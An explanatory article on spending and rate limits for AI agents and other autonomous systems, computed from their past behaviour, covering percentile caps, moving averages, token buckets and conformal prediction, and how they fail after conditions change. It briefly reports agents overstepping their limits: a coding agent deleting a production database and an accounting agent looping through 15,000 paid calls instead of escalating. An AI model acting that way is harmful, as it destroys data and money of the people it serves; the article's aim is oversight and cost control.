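# Limits on Autonomous Systems Set from Past Behaviour, and How They Fail When Conditions Change

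## What it means to limit a system by its own past

Many automated systems work under limits calculated from their own past behaviour. A company may let a purchasing program spend up to twice its usual daily amount, or hold back any order larger than 95 per cent of its earlier orders. Such limits are easy to set up, and they fit each system closely as long as its circumstances stay roughly the same.

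An autonomous system is a program that acts without a person approving each step. A trading program buys and sells shares, often many times a second. A reordering program tracks a shop's stock and orders more from the supplier when an item runs low. AI agents are the newest kind. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that takes in information from its environment, reasons over it with some autonomy, and acts toward goals a user has specified. Such an agent may have a budget and a stored means of payment.

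Wang and colleagues reviewed 695 documented incidents involving agents in real use and found that what a person can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends heavily on how people have deployed it, not only on the underlying model. In one of their examples, from July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. A limit can stop actions that a person who checks only at the end would miss, because it applies to every action whether or not anyone is watching.

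An action limit is a rule that stops, delays or flags an autonomous system's action once it passes a set size, rate or cost. A percentile cap usually restricts size. The 95th percentile is the value that 95 per cent of a set of numbers do not exceed, so if 95 of a trading program's last 100 orders were for 1,000 shares or fewer, a cap at that percentile holds back the next order above 1,000. A rate limit restricts the number of actions in a given time, such as ten orders an hour from a reordering program to its supplier. A spend ceiling restricts total cost, so an AI agent with a ceiling of $500 a month cannot make a purchase that would take its total for the month above $500.

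When a system reaches a hard limit, the limit blocks the action, while an alert only notifies someone. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare offers both. Its *Budget alerts* are emails sent when an account's spending in the current billing period crosses a dollar amount the customer has chosen. Its AI Gateway, a service through which firms route their requests to AI models, has a hard limit. Once a customer reaches the budget, Cloudflare blocks further requests by default. In November, Cloudflare extended spending caps to two of its computing products (*Introducing Spend Management*, 2026), but only for customers who opt in.

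### A $50,000 bill in under an hour

A global financial-services company gave an AI agent the job of reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger, with direct read and write access to its internal billing databases. The agent met a corrupted null value (a null marks missing data in a database), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another in a loop, instead of stopping or passing the problem to a person. Each attempt used paid API calls, which are requests from one program to another. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, the agent made more than 15,000 of these calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

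The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report by Google Cloud's security arm on how companies use AI and how it goes wrong. It reached a wider public through trade press coverage such as Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retold it in detail on the blog of a small firm that runs its own agents.

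The figures work out to more than four calls a second at roughly three dollars a call. No single call was alarming, so a cap on the size of each call would have let all 15,000 through. The problem was the rate and the running total. Churchill therefore argues for a check before each paid call, against both a cumulative budget and a cap on the call rate, and imagines the agent stopping at call 200. At the incident's average pace and price, the agent would have reached that point in less than a minute and spent about $670.

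An alert would have done much less, because someone has to read it and act on it, and here everything was over within the hour. PPC Land repeats an example from Cloudflare in which a runaway software-building job used 50 million tokens (the units of text by which AI providers charge) over a weekend, when an email may well go unread until Monday. InfoQ (2026) makes a related complaint about cloud budgets after the "DN42 incident", in which an agent had a credential with unrestricted rights to set up cloud resources and no spending limit. It says that budget controls work at invoice time, and recommends blocking agents from using expensive types of machine and sending alerts when a machine starts instead of basing them on the bill.

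Spending caps address only part of the harm, though. The accounting agent disrupted transactions because it could write to live databases, and a spending cap does little to limit that access. Churchill would have let the agent propose corrections and had a person or a second check apply them.

### Why designers turn to history

Churchill's figure of 200 is only an illustration. If the financial company had wanted a real cap on its agent's calls, nobody could have known whether 200 an hour or 2,000 was right until the agent had run for a while. A quiet afternoon may need a few dozen calls and the end of the quarter several thousand. The people who built the agent may know least about how many it will need, since they do not keep the ledger.

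The problem is harder for a provider with many customers, because one number has to suit all of them. Cloudflare's *Budget alerts now on by default for Pay-as-you-go accounts* announced a $10 threshold for every eligible account that had no alert yet. That figure is sensible for a hobbyist, but a business that spends thousands a month gets the email early in each billing cycle and learns nothing from it.

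A provider can instead base each account's limit on that account's past behaviour. It already keeps spending records for billing, so a rule such as "twice what this account usually spends" gives each customer a different limit without anyone having to study them. Tom's Hardware reported on an account that was typically charged around $180 a month until someone stole its API key and ran up $82,314.44. Some companies spend that much in an ordinary month, but it was more than 450 times this account's usual amount, so almost any rule that compared current spending with past spending would have caught the theft early.

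However, the record has to be broken down at the right level. PPC Land points out that when every engineer in a company shares one key, the record shows only a total for the account. One person's runaway job can then go unnoticed among the ordinary spending of hundreds of colleagues.

A more basic difficulty is that a comparison with the past measures how unusual an action is, while the designer wants to know how harmful it is. The method works because the two often go together. Little Bear Apps, a small maker of monitoring software, recommends its history-based alert for anomalies that fall within a customer's budget but are still unusual, and most of these may be innocent. Harm that does not look unusual is the more expensive problem, because a theft can grow very large before anyone notices it. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a theft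 from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In March attackers stole one of its keys and used $600,000 worth of credits, which METR was not paying for, and nobody noticed for weeks. If an account already spends on that scale in ordinary months, a comparison with its past may not reveal such a theft.

### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company has an AI agent that buys supplies for its workshop. In the 30 days it has been running, the agent has spent between $80 and $100 a day, reaching $100 on several days. The company now wants to limit the agent's daily spending.

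Its designer takes the 30 days as the window, the period of past data used to set the limit. The 95th percentile of the 30 daily totals is $100, which becomes the baseline, the past figure against which the company compares new spending. The designer applies a multiplier of 2 to leave room for a busy day, giving a limit of $200 a day. This is a hard limit, so a purchase that would take the day's total above $200 does not go through.

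The limit looks objective because it comes from the agent's own records, but it also depends on the 30, the 95 and the 2, which a person chose. Other choices would have given a different limit from the same records.

The designer must also decide whether to update the baseline over time. With a fixed baseline, the company computes the $100 once and keeps it until someone changes it. The limit next year is still $200, whatever the agent has bought in the meantime.

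With a rolling baseline, the company recomputes the figure each night, adding the newest day to the window and dropping the oldest. If the agent comes to spend $120 on most days, the baseline eventually becomes $120 and the limit $240. This kind of rise, which comes from the recorded behaviour itself without anyone deciding on it, is called upward drift. A rise can also be deliberate. Baseline inflation means changing one's behaviour, or the record of it, to get a higher baseline. For example, a workshop manager who wants a higher limit could have the agent buy more than it needs for a few weeks.

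Little Bear Apps uses a rolling baseline. Every 15 minutes, its software compares current hourly costs with a baseline from the previous 24 hours and sends an alert if any measure exceeds 200 per cent of that baseline. The multiplier is 2, as in the workshop, but the baseline covers one day instead of thirty.

An absolute ceiling does not depend on the agent's record. The owner of the workshop decides how much the company could afford to lose in a day before anyone looked, and sets the limit at $1,000. That limit is the same on the agent's first day as on its thousandth. A limit based on history is weakest on the first day. Concentrate AI, another software vendor, tells customers that its alert for anomalous spending needs a few weeks of consistent use to establish a baseline, and that it is a poor fit for very new or highly irregular accounts. For those accounts, the vendor advises adding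 a low-balance alert, which triggers at a fixed amount.

With only an absolute ceiling of $1,000, the purchasing agent could spend ten times its usual amount every day and never reach the limit. A company can use both, with the $200 limit to catch odd behaviour and the $1,000 ceiling to bound the loss if the first limit rises or fails. Either one works only if the provider enforces it. Tom's Hardware also covered a Google Cloud customer who woke up to a bill of about $18,000 despite a $7 budget, after an attacker sent some 60,000 requests through a forgotten public key. The charges had exceeded a spending cap of $1,400.

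### False stops and misses

All of this assumes that the 30 days still describe the workshop. That is no longer true after a regime change, which is a lasting shift in the conditions that produced the data. A single rush order does not count, because conditions return to normal the next day. Suppose instead that the company opens a second workshop of the same size, and in the same month its supplier raises prices by half. The agent now needs $240 to $300 a day to do what it did before, but the limit is still $200, so the agent reaches it every day.

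Each of those blocked purchases is a false stop, where a limit blocks or flags an action that was right in the circumstances. A regime change can also produce the opposite error, a miss, where a limit lets a harmful action through. If the company closes most of its workshop and needs only $25 of supplies a day, the agent can waste $175 a day without exceeding the limit.

Ordinary workloads can also cause false stops. Little Bear Apps warns that a job which runs once a day will show a 24-fold spike in the hour when it runs, because the software compares that hour, which holds the whole day's cost, with an average over 24 hours. Steady growth in a customer's traffic may also set off repeated alerts. As the company points out, this second problem corrects itself because the baseline adapts within 24 hours, but a fault that lasts more than a day would enter the baseline in the same way.

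A designer can sometimes choose a limit that avoids both errors. The accounting agent's loop may have been so far above any normal workload that a cap somewhere in between would have stopped only the loop. But no limit can avoid both errors when right and wrong actions overlap in size. Suppose the workshop legitimately needs to spend up to $180 on the day before a public holiday, and a fault that makes the agent order things twice produces daily totals of $150 or more. A limit of $200 never blocks a legitimate purchase, but it misses every faulty day with a total between $150 and $200. Setting the limit at $140 catches all the faulty days but also cuts short legitimate ones above that amount. Lowering the limit reduces misses at the risk of more false stops, because the limit responds only to the amount. To reduce both errors at once, the company would need other information, such as whether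 the same order had already gone out that morning.

Where to put the limit then depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which varies a great deal. A false stop in a reordering program may leave a pharmacy without a medicine. If the limit only triggers an alert, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of someone's time, although people who receive many such alerts tend to stop reading them. Designers can also make the stop less disruptive. Cloudflare lets AI Gateway customers send requests to a fallback model once the budget runs out, so that a hard cap does not halt their engineers' work. The purchasing agent's owner could similarly hold any purchase above $200 until a person has reviewed it, which would make a false stop less harmful as long as someone is available to do the review.

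## How a limit is computed from a record of past actions

The designer set the purchasing agent's $200 limit by taking the 95th percentile of its spending over a 30-day window and multiplying it by 2. The designer also made three choices that are easier to overlook: to total purchases by day, to use this agent's record instead of the whole company's, and to have the limit block purchases instead of sending an email. Changing any of these choices changes which actions the limit stops.

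### What to count, and for whom

A limit can apply to a single request, to a session (a run of related requests, such as one conversation or one job) or to a period such as a day. A limit on single requests would have missed the accounting agent's loop, because each call was cheap. A limit on a session or a day can miss a single unusual action. If the purchasing agent usually buys ten items a day at $10 each and one day buys a single item for $150 instead, the total is still under the $200 daily limit.

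Cloudflare uses different units for different purposes. Its *User Insights* dashboard for AI Gateway customers uses the cost of a session. Its *Volumetric Abuse Detection*, which suggests rate limits to the owners of web services, counts each session's requests in ten-minute periods. It counts them separately for each operation because a login page and a password-reset page receive different amounts of traffic.

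The record must also be tied to a particular user. When requests carry no user identity, Cloudflare groups them under a single anonymous identifier, which hides changes in any one user's behaviour, as a shared key does.

A longer window supplies more data, but the oldest data may be out of date. User Insights uses 30 days of data and Volumetric Abuse Detection uses seven. The window should also be long enough to include ordinary peaks. A two-week window may miss the month end, when an accounting agent is likely to be busiest. The designer then decides how often to recompute the baseline. A rolling baseline follows gradual growth, but it lags behind sudden changes and can drift upward. Many designs also set a minimum amount, so that a hundredfold jump from one cent to a dollar does not count as an anomaly.

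Once a limit is computed, operators must decide what happens when an agent reaches it. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, recommends in *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* that an agent under sustained heavy use slow down as it nears its daily budget, and that a single runaway session stop altogether. AWS also advises customers to check budgets before each call and outside the agent's own control loop, so that a manipulated prompt cannot make the agent bypass the checks.

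### Three formulas

For a percentile cap, the designer sorts the n past values from smallest to largest. Write x(k) for the k-th smallest, p for the chosen percentile as a fraction, and m for the multiplier:

k = p × n, rounded up

limit = m × x(k)

With 30 daily totals and p = 0.95, p × n is 28.5, so k is 29. The baseline is therefore the second-highest total, which is $100 for the purchasing agent.

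The second common rule uses the mean of the past values and their standard deviation s, a measure of how far they typically lie from the mean:

limit = mean + L × s

The designer sets the limit L standard deviations above the mean, usually choosing 2 or 3 for L. If the purchasing agent's totals averaged $90 with a standard deviation of $7, then L = 3 gives a limit of $111, a little over half the percentile cap computed from the same record. The rule is popular because, when values follow a bell curve, only about one in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean.

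The number of tokens AI agents use varies greatly between tasks, and a few very large tasks give the distribution a long tail instead of a bell curve. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. Token use also varied between runs of the same task. The largest of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, but in extreme cases it used 30 times as many.

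Rare expensive sessions distort the mean and, even more, the standard deviation. Suppose 29 of an agent's last 30 sessions cost $5 each and one cost $150. The mean is $9.83 and the standard deviation is $26.47, so a limit set three standard deviations above the mean (L = 3) is about $89. Without the $150 session, it would be $5. The 95th percentile is $5 with or without that session, so a cap of twice the 95th percentile stays at $10. One unusual session therefore affects the percentile cap much less. But if the $150 session was a legitimate large job, the cap will keep blocking such jobs as long as they occur only once in 30 sessions.

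An exponentially weighted moving average gives recent values more weight than old ones. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* credits the method to Roberts, who introduced it in 1959 for monitoring industrial processes. After each new value x(i), the average z(i) becomes:

z(i) = λ × x(i) + (1 − λ) × z(i−1)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the starting value z(0) is usually the average of some preliminary data. With λ = 0.25, the newest value makes up 25 per cent of the average, the one before it 18.75 per cent, and so on. According to SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, part of the manual for a statistics package, a weight of 2/(w+1) gives the same long-run control limits as a plain moving average over w values. A 30-day window therefore corresponds to a weight of about 0.065.

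A designer can set tomorrow's limit at m × z, where z is a moving average of daily spending and m is a multiplier. If z is $90 and the purchasing agent spends $120 today, a weight of λ = 0.25 on today's spending raises z to $97.50. With m = 2, the limit rises from $180 to $195.

Industrial engineers more often keep the mean fixed and watch z itself. They raise an alarm when z exceeds the following amount, where σ is the standard deviation of single values (the formula holds once the chart has run for a while):

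mean + L × σ × √(λ / (2 − λ))

An example from Montana State University uses 16 values with a mean of 0, σ = 1, λ = 0.25 and L = 3. None of the values exceeds 3, so a limit of 3 on single values would not have triggered. But the alarm level for z is 1.13, and z crosses it on the last value, after several in a row above the mean. The method is therefore good at detecting small, persistent changes, such as an agent starting to waste a little on every job. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) suggests using limits of this kind, instead of an arbitrary constant, to detect that someone has secretly swapped the model inside an agent. The designer still has to choose L and λ, so the limits remain partly arbitrary.

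### Cloudflare's rule for AI sessions

Cloudflare (2026) announced User Insights in August. *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, by Lu, Johnson and Kumar, explains the reasoning behind its thresholds. Cloudflare takes the 95th percentile of each user's session costs over the last 30 days, whether the user is a human or an agent, and doubles it. It also takes the 99th percentile of session costs across the organisation. A session raises an alert only if it costs more than both figures. In Cloudflare's internal traffic, the 99th percentile was $200.

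The two tests sort sessions into four categories. The table shows the results for invented users at a company where the 99th percentile is also $200.

| User's 95th percentile | Twice that | New session | Above the user's threshold? | Above $200? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $300 | $400 | Yes | Yes | Alert |
| $5 | $10 | $50 | Yes | No | Ignored, as too small a sum |
| $150 | $300 | $250 | No | Yes | Ignored, as normal for this user |
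| $5 | $10 | $6 | No | No | Ignored, as ordinary |

Cloudflare ignores the $50 session to avoid alerting administrators about small sums. Lu and colleagues mention a user whose spending jumps 500-fold but still comes to only a few cents. The $250 session is expensive, but the user who ran it often runs expensive sessions.

Since a session must pass both tests to trigger an alert, the threshold is in effect the larger of the two figures. For any user whose 95th percentile is below $100, that is the company-wide $200. This probably covers most users at Cloudflare, where 95 per cent of all sessions cost $20 or less. Personal history matters only for heavy users, whose threshold it raises. The personal baseline therefore reduces false alarms, but it never catches a session that the company-wide figure alone would miss.

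Under Cloudflare's own figures, a $50 session raises no alert, even from an agent that always spends $5. Yet one of Lu and colleagues' arguments for the design is that plain dollar thresholds could miss this tenfold jump. The session would raise an alert at a company with cheaper sessions overall, such as one with a 99th percentile of $40.

The threshold in Cloudflare's company-wide test is also a baseline, although Cloudflare labels the test "absolute". It is a percentile of past sessions, so it will rise if everyone's sessions become more expensive. Using a percentile also roughly fixes how many sessions are candidates for an alert. A company with 10,000 sessions a month will have about 100 above its own 99th percentile, however many of them are harmful. This sensibly keeps the list short enough for someone to read.

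User Insights alerts administrators to users who have departed from their usual pattern, but it does not block them, and a person then has to find out why the pattern changed. By itself, it would not have stopped the accounting agent's loop. Stopping the loop would have required one of AI Gateway's dollar budgets, which a company can set for each user or each model, according to Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026).

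### Amazon's multiples of normal

In *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, AWS advises customers to collect two to four weeks of operating data before they set any threshold, because a detector with too little history produces false alarms and people stop trusting it. AWS then recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three.

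For faults peculiar to agents, AWS adds simple multiples:

- five times the session average for tokens, which may mean that the agent is reasoning in a loop
- three times the baseline rate for tool calls
- twice the historical average for the cost of a workflow involving several agents
- twofold growth per hour for stored memory

AWS calls these reasonable initial thresholds and does not derive them from data. Separate measurements help with diagnosis, because too many tool calls and too much stored memory need different fixes.

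AWS's multiplier of five and Cloudflare's of two can't be compared directly, because AWS multiplies an average and Cloudflare a 95th percentile. For the purchasing agent, five times the average is $450 and twice the 95th percentile is $200. The order can reverse for an agent with uneven costs. If nine sessions in ten cost $1 and the tenth costs $20, the average is $2.90 and five times that is $14.50, so every $20 session sets off an alert. The 95th percentile is $20, and twice that is $40, which none of these sessions reaches.

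CloudWatch, the AWS monitoring service, can calculate a band of expected values instead of using fixed multiples. It models hourly, daily and weekly patterns, and AWS trains it on up to two weeks of data. Two weeks include each weekday only twice, so the weekly pattern is based on very little data. Customers can turn the detector on with even less. According to AWS's *Create a CloudWatch alarm based on anomaly detection*, the band for a new measurement may take three hours to appear and two weeks to become accurate.

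### Rate limits and the token bucket

Most ordinary rate limits on APIs do not compare a program with its past at all. They use a method called the token bucket, in which a token is permission to make one request and has nothing to do with the tokens of text that AI providers charge for. The bucket holds at most B tokens and refills at r tokens a second. Each request removes one token, and when the bucket is empty, requests fail. If the program sends nothing for t seconds, the bucket then holds:

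tokens now = the smaller of B and (tokens before + r × t)

AWS uses this method for EC2, its service for renting computers. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* lists one type of request with a bucket of 100 tokens and a refill rate of 20 a second. A program that has been idle can therefore send 100 of these requests at once, then 20 a second after that. An empty bucket refills after five seconds without requests. Over T seconds, the program can send at most B + r × T requests, where B is the bucket size and r is the refill rate, or 1,300 in a minute.

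The method also works for quantities other than requests. Loyola University Chicago's *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains that in computer networks, a data packet of size S removes S tokens. Similarly, a designer could make a $30 purchase remove 30 tokens.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses token buckets for its API. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that capacity refills continuously instead of resetting at fixed intervals, and that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second. A program that sends ten requests in one second can receive errors even if it sends nothing else that minute. The error message usually includes the number of seconds to wait before trying again.

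Anthropic places each organisation in a tier according to its past usage and account standing, and higher tiers have higher limits. Within a tier, the limits do not change with an organisation's recent usage.

Such limits can be far too high to catch a fault. The accounting agent's loop averaged about 250 calls a minute, whereas Anthropic's standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 start at 4,000 requests a minute. A loop at that rate could run all day without exceeding the request limit, so a monthly spend cap would have to stop it instead.

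### How few values a high percentile rests on

A percentile cap looks precise, but it depends on the few largest values in the record. Probability theory gives the size of the problem, on the assumption that conditions have not changed. Take n past values and one new one. If nothing distinguishes the new value from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when someone sorts them all. It exceeds the k-th smallest past value only if it lands in one of the top n + 1 − k places. So:

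chance of exceeding x(k) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

With 30 values and k = 29, the chance is 2/31, or 6.5 per cent, instead of the 5 per cent that "95th percentile" suggests. Even the highest of 30 values has a 1 in 31 chance of being exceeded, which is 3.2 per cent, so a record of 30 cannot supply a 99th percentile in any useful sense. With 1,000 values and k = 950, the chance is 51/1,001, or 5.1 per cent. The 990th value gives 1.1 per cent. (If several past values are equal, as with the purchasing agent's $100 days, the chance can be lower.)

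These percentages are averages over all the records an agent might have produced. A designer has only one record, which may have come from a quiet month or a busy one. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, study this variation for conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that set thresholds by ranking past values. When the values are independent, the share of future values at or below x(k) follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. In their example, a threshold set from 30 values should let through at least 90 per cent of future values on average, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it lets through fewer than 85 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of fewer than 80 per cent.

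When the baseline is the 29th of 30 values, the same distribution gives an 18 per cent chance that at least one future value in ten will exceed it, which is twice the share the designer intended. It also gives a 12 per cent chance that fewer than one in fifty will. The designer cannot tell from the record which of these has happened.

More data narrows the range. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the share of values above the threshold has a variance of a(1 − a)/(n + 2), where a is the average share and n is the number of recorded values. Quadrupling the number of values therefore roughly halves the typical error. For the 95th percentile, the typical error is 4.3 percentage points with 30 values and 0.7 with 1,000. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 values for this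 reason. With 1,000 values, a threshold meant to let 90 per cent through will typically let through between 88 and 92 per cent.

A multiplier reduces false stops but adds uncertainty, because the formula gives the chance of exceeding the baseline, not the chance of exceeding twice the baseline. The chance of exceeding twice the baseline depends on how quickly large values become rarer as they increase. Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's sessions cost more than the baseline. If doubling any amount halves the share of sessions that exceed it, 2.5 per cent will cost more than twice the baseline. If doubling cuts that share to an eighth, only 0.6 per cent will. A record of 30 sessions, with perhaps one above the baseline, is too short to distinguish between these cases.

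### An agent with no history

A new agent has no past values to sort, and when it has only a few, even the highest is a poor guide. The next value has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding the highest of n past values, so an agent needs 19 values to bring that chance down to 5 per cent and 99 to bring it down to 1 per cent. An agent that summarises support tickets every three hours, which Lu and colleagues mention, would complete 99 sessions in less than two weeks. An agent that runs one job a day would need more than three months, and a 30-day window would never hold that many values.

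The designer can wait for data, as AWS advises, and use an absolute ceiling in the meantime. The July version of Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* offered no threshold for an operation until at least 50 different sessions had used it within 24 hours. The current version still requires enough traffic, and it also gives a confidence rating for each suggested threshold. When confidence is low, Cloudflare advises customers to log violations for a while and check them for false alarms before they start blocking.

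Anthropic may start new organisations in what it calls the Evaluation tier, with limits below the standard ones, and raises those limits automatically as the organisation builds up a history. This protects the provider against fraud, but it also holds back honest customers who need a lot of capacity from the start.

A limit can be computed from the record of a similar agent, but agents that run on different models may not be similar enough for this to work. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. A company that changes the model inside an agent may therefore need to treat it as new, even if its name and job stay the same.

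Asking the agent what a task will cost does not help much either. The models' forecasts had a correlation of at most 0.39 with their actual use and were consistently too low. A trial run predicts cost better. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested this on coding tasks, describing each one in several ways, from a full specification that included the solution to the raw output of a failed test. A single eleven-cent run predicted the cost of the same task under other descriptions and settings with a typical error of 36 per cent, compared with 161 per cent without any measurement.

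That is accurate enough for a rough first limit on a coding agent, provided the designer leaves plenty of room for the occasional very expensive run. It would be little use for the purchasing agent, whose spending depends on what the workshop runs out of over several weeks.

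## What a change of conditions does to the calculation

The formula for how often a new value will exceed the k-th smallest of n past values holds only if the old and new values are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. If someone wrote the purchasing agent's last 30 daily totals and today's total on cards and shuffled them, nobody should be able to tell which card was today's. After a large rise in spending, today's card would be easy to identify because it would have the largest number.

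Conformal prediction turns this ranking argument into an explicit guarantee. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate α and sets the threshold at x(k), where:

k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

If the data are exchangeable, a new value stays at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the shape of the distribution. Statisticians call this probability the coverage. With 30 values and α = 0.05, k is 30, so the threshold is the highest value on record, whereas a plain 95th percentile would be the second highest.

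This correction accounts for short records but not for changed conditions. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) tested the standard method on two and a half years of Australian electricity data from the 1990s, using it to put ranges around forecasts of how much power two states would exchange. The ranges were meant to contain 90 per cent of the actual values but contained only 85.2 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the same data into random order, the share rose to 89.9 per cent. Shuffling changed only the order of the data, so the shortfall came from conditions drifting over time.

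### Level, variability and extremes

As the workshop's expansion and closure showed, a rise in legitimate spending causes false stops, and a fall makes misses more likely.

Variability can change while the average stays the same. Suppose the workshop's supplier starts charging for delivery, so the agent switches from spending $90 every day to spending $450 every fifth day. It spends no more than before, but the $200 limit now blocks every order. The opposite change lets through orders that should be blocked. If the agent has been placing $450 orders under a higher limit and goes back to $90 a day, the percentile cap is still $900, ten times what the agent needs. Barber and colleagues describe the same pattern in conformal prediction, where coverage may fall below the target when variance rises and exceed it when variance falls. They add that nobody can tell in advance which to expect without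 further assumptions.

A change in extreme values is harder to see because most days look the same as before. Suppose a machine in the workshop used to need a $600 repair once a year and now needs one every month. One repair day in 30 is too few to raise the percentile cap, so the limit blocks every repair. A record of completed purchases leaves out the refused repairs, so those days look ordinary and the change stays hidden.

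A limit set three standard deviations above the mean tends to fail in the other direction, by becoming too high. One $600 repair approved by hand would raise it from $111 to almost $390, and large faults could pass until that repair drops out of the window.

### How much of the guarantee can be lost

Barber and colleagues worked out the most coverage that a change of conditions can cost. They measure change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Give each past value a weight w(i) between 0 and 1. Let d(i) be the total variation distance between the data in their actual order and the data with past value i and the new value swapped. Then:

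lost coverage ≤ sum of w(i) × d(i), divided by (1 + sum of w(i))

If the data are exchangeable, swapping two values makes no difference, so every d(i) is 0 and no coverage is lost. The bound assumes nothing about how conditions change, which also makes it pessimistic. Suppose the purchasing agent's circumstances changed completely k days ago. With equal weights on 30 days, the loss could be as large as (30 − k)/31. The possible loss is nearly the whole guarantee on the first day and still 48 percentage points after 15 days.

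Actual losses of coverage are often smaller. Barber and colleagues simulated a series of 2,000 values with two abrupt changes, aiming for 90 per cent coverage. The standard method covered 83.5 per cent on average, with steep drops after each change. When they gave each value 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, coverage rose to 88.4 per cent.

When each step back in time multiplies the weight by ρ, the loss k steps after an abrupt change is at most ρ to the power k. A smaller ρ makes the weight on old data shrink faster, but a designer cannot make it arbitrarily small. The method treats the unseen new value as infinitely large and gives it a weight of 1, which is at least 1 − ρ of the total. If that share exceeds the permitted error rate, the threshold becomes infinite. A 95 per cent limit therefore requires a ρ of at least 0.95, and at 0.95 the bound takes 59 days to fall to five percentage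 points. A limit that must rarely be exceeded needs a lot of data, and after an abrupt change most of the available data come from the old conditions.

One way to lose less is to rank something more stable than total spending. Barber and colleagues show that the loss depends on the distribution of the forecast errors, which can stay much the same while the raw data change. If the purchasing agent's designer ranked spending per job instead of spending per day, opening a second workshop might not disturb the ranking at all, though a price rise still would.

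### Two days up, four weeks down

For a particular rule, we can calculate exactly how long the limit lags. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $100 every day for a month, and its legitimate need then triples to $300 a day. Whether the rule sets the limit at twice the 95th percentile of daily spending or twice the mean, the starting limit is $200. The agent buys as much as the limit allows, and the designer recomputes the limit each night from completed purchases.

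Under the percentile cap, the baseline is the second-highest value in the window, so it stays at $100 after the first $200 day. A second $200 day raises the baseline to $200 and the limit to $400. From the third day, the agent can buy everything it needs, after a total shortfall of $200.

When the limit is based on the mean, each new day replaces only one of 30 values. The limit rises to $207, $214 and then $221, and passes $300 only after 11 days at the cap. By then the agent has spent about $650 less than it needed. If its earlier spending had averaged $90, the limit would have started at $180 and taken 14 days to pass $300. The designer could cut the 11 days to eight by recording what the agent tried to spend, but blocked attempts caused by a fault would then raise the limit too.

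Now suppose need stays at $300 for a month and then returns to $100. By then the limit is $600 under both rules. The table also includes a limit of twice an exponentially weighted moving average, with a weight of 0.25 on the newest day.

| Limit | Days at the cap before $300 is allowed | One week after need falls | Two weeks after | 29 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the 95th percentile of 30 days | 2 | $600 | $600 | $200 |
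| Twice the 30-day mean | 11 | $507 | $413 | $213 |
| Twice the moving average | 2 | $253 | $207 | $200 |

The percentile cap stays the same for four weeks and then drops overnight. When the baseline is the k-th smallest of n values, n + 1 − k high days are enough to raise it, but it takes k low days to bring it back down. For the purchasing agent, these numbers are 2 and 29. A busy period of only two consecutive $300 days would keep the limit at $600 for the next 29 days. A cap set at a high percentile therefore loosens faster than it tightens, and the difference grows with the percentile.

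On any of those 29 days, a fault could waste $500 without reaching the limit, compared with $100 before the busy period. Heavy waste would also enter the window and keep the limit high for longer, which is a form of upward drift.

The moving average looks best in the table, but it adapts just as fast to quiet periods. If the workshop closes for a week and the agent buys nothing, the moving average's limit falls from $200 to $27. The agent must then spend up to its limit every day for six days before it can spend $100 again. The percentile cap would still be $200 after the closure.

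A designer could also reverse the asymmetry by allowing automatic adjustments only to tighten limits. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose such a control system for AI agents in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*. A busy period could not loosen the limit, but after a lasting rise in need, the agent would keep hitting it until a person intervened. They use the term "calibration decay" for settings that no longer fit because the environment has changed. They have not yet tested the system empirically.

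### Correcting the limit after each error

Instead of waiting for the window to fill with new data, a designer can adjust the percentile itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by tracking a single number. Let α be the error rate the designer wants and α(t) the rate used to set the threshold at step t. The threshold is the value that a share 1 − α(t) of the recent record does not exceed. If the new value exceeds the threshold, err(t) is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Then:

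α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

The step size γ controls how fast the limit reacts, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of 5 per cent, each breach lowers α(t) by 0.00475, which raises the threshold. Each step without a breach raises α(t) by 0.00025, so 19 such steps offset one breach. A larger γ makes the limit adapt faster but also swing more.

The rule restores the long-run error rate whatever the data do. After T steps, the average error rate differs from the target by at most:

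(the larger of α(1) and 1 − α(1), plus γ) / (T × γ)

For a target of 5 per cent, a starting rate of 5 per cent and γ = 0.005, this comes to 191/T. The rule therefore needs 19,100 steps to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the target. A company that limits individual sessions and runs 1,000 a day would reach that number in under three weeks, while the purchasing agent, with one total a day, would need 52 years.

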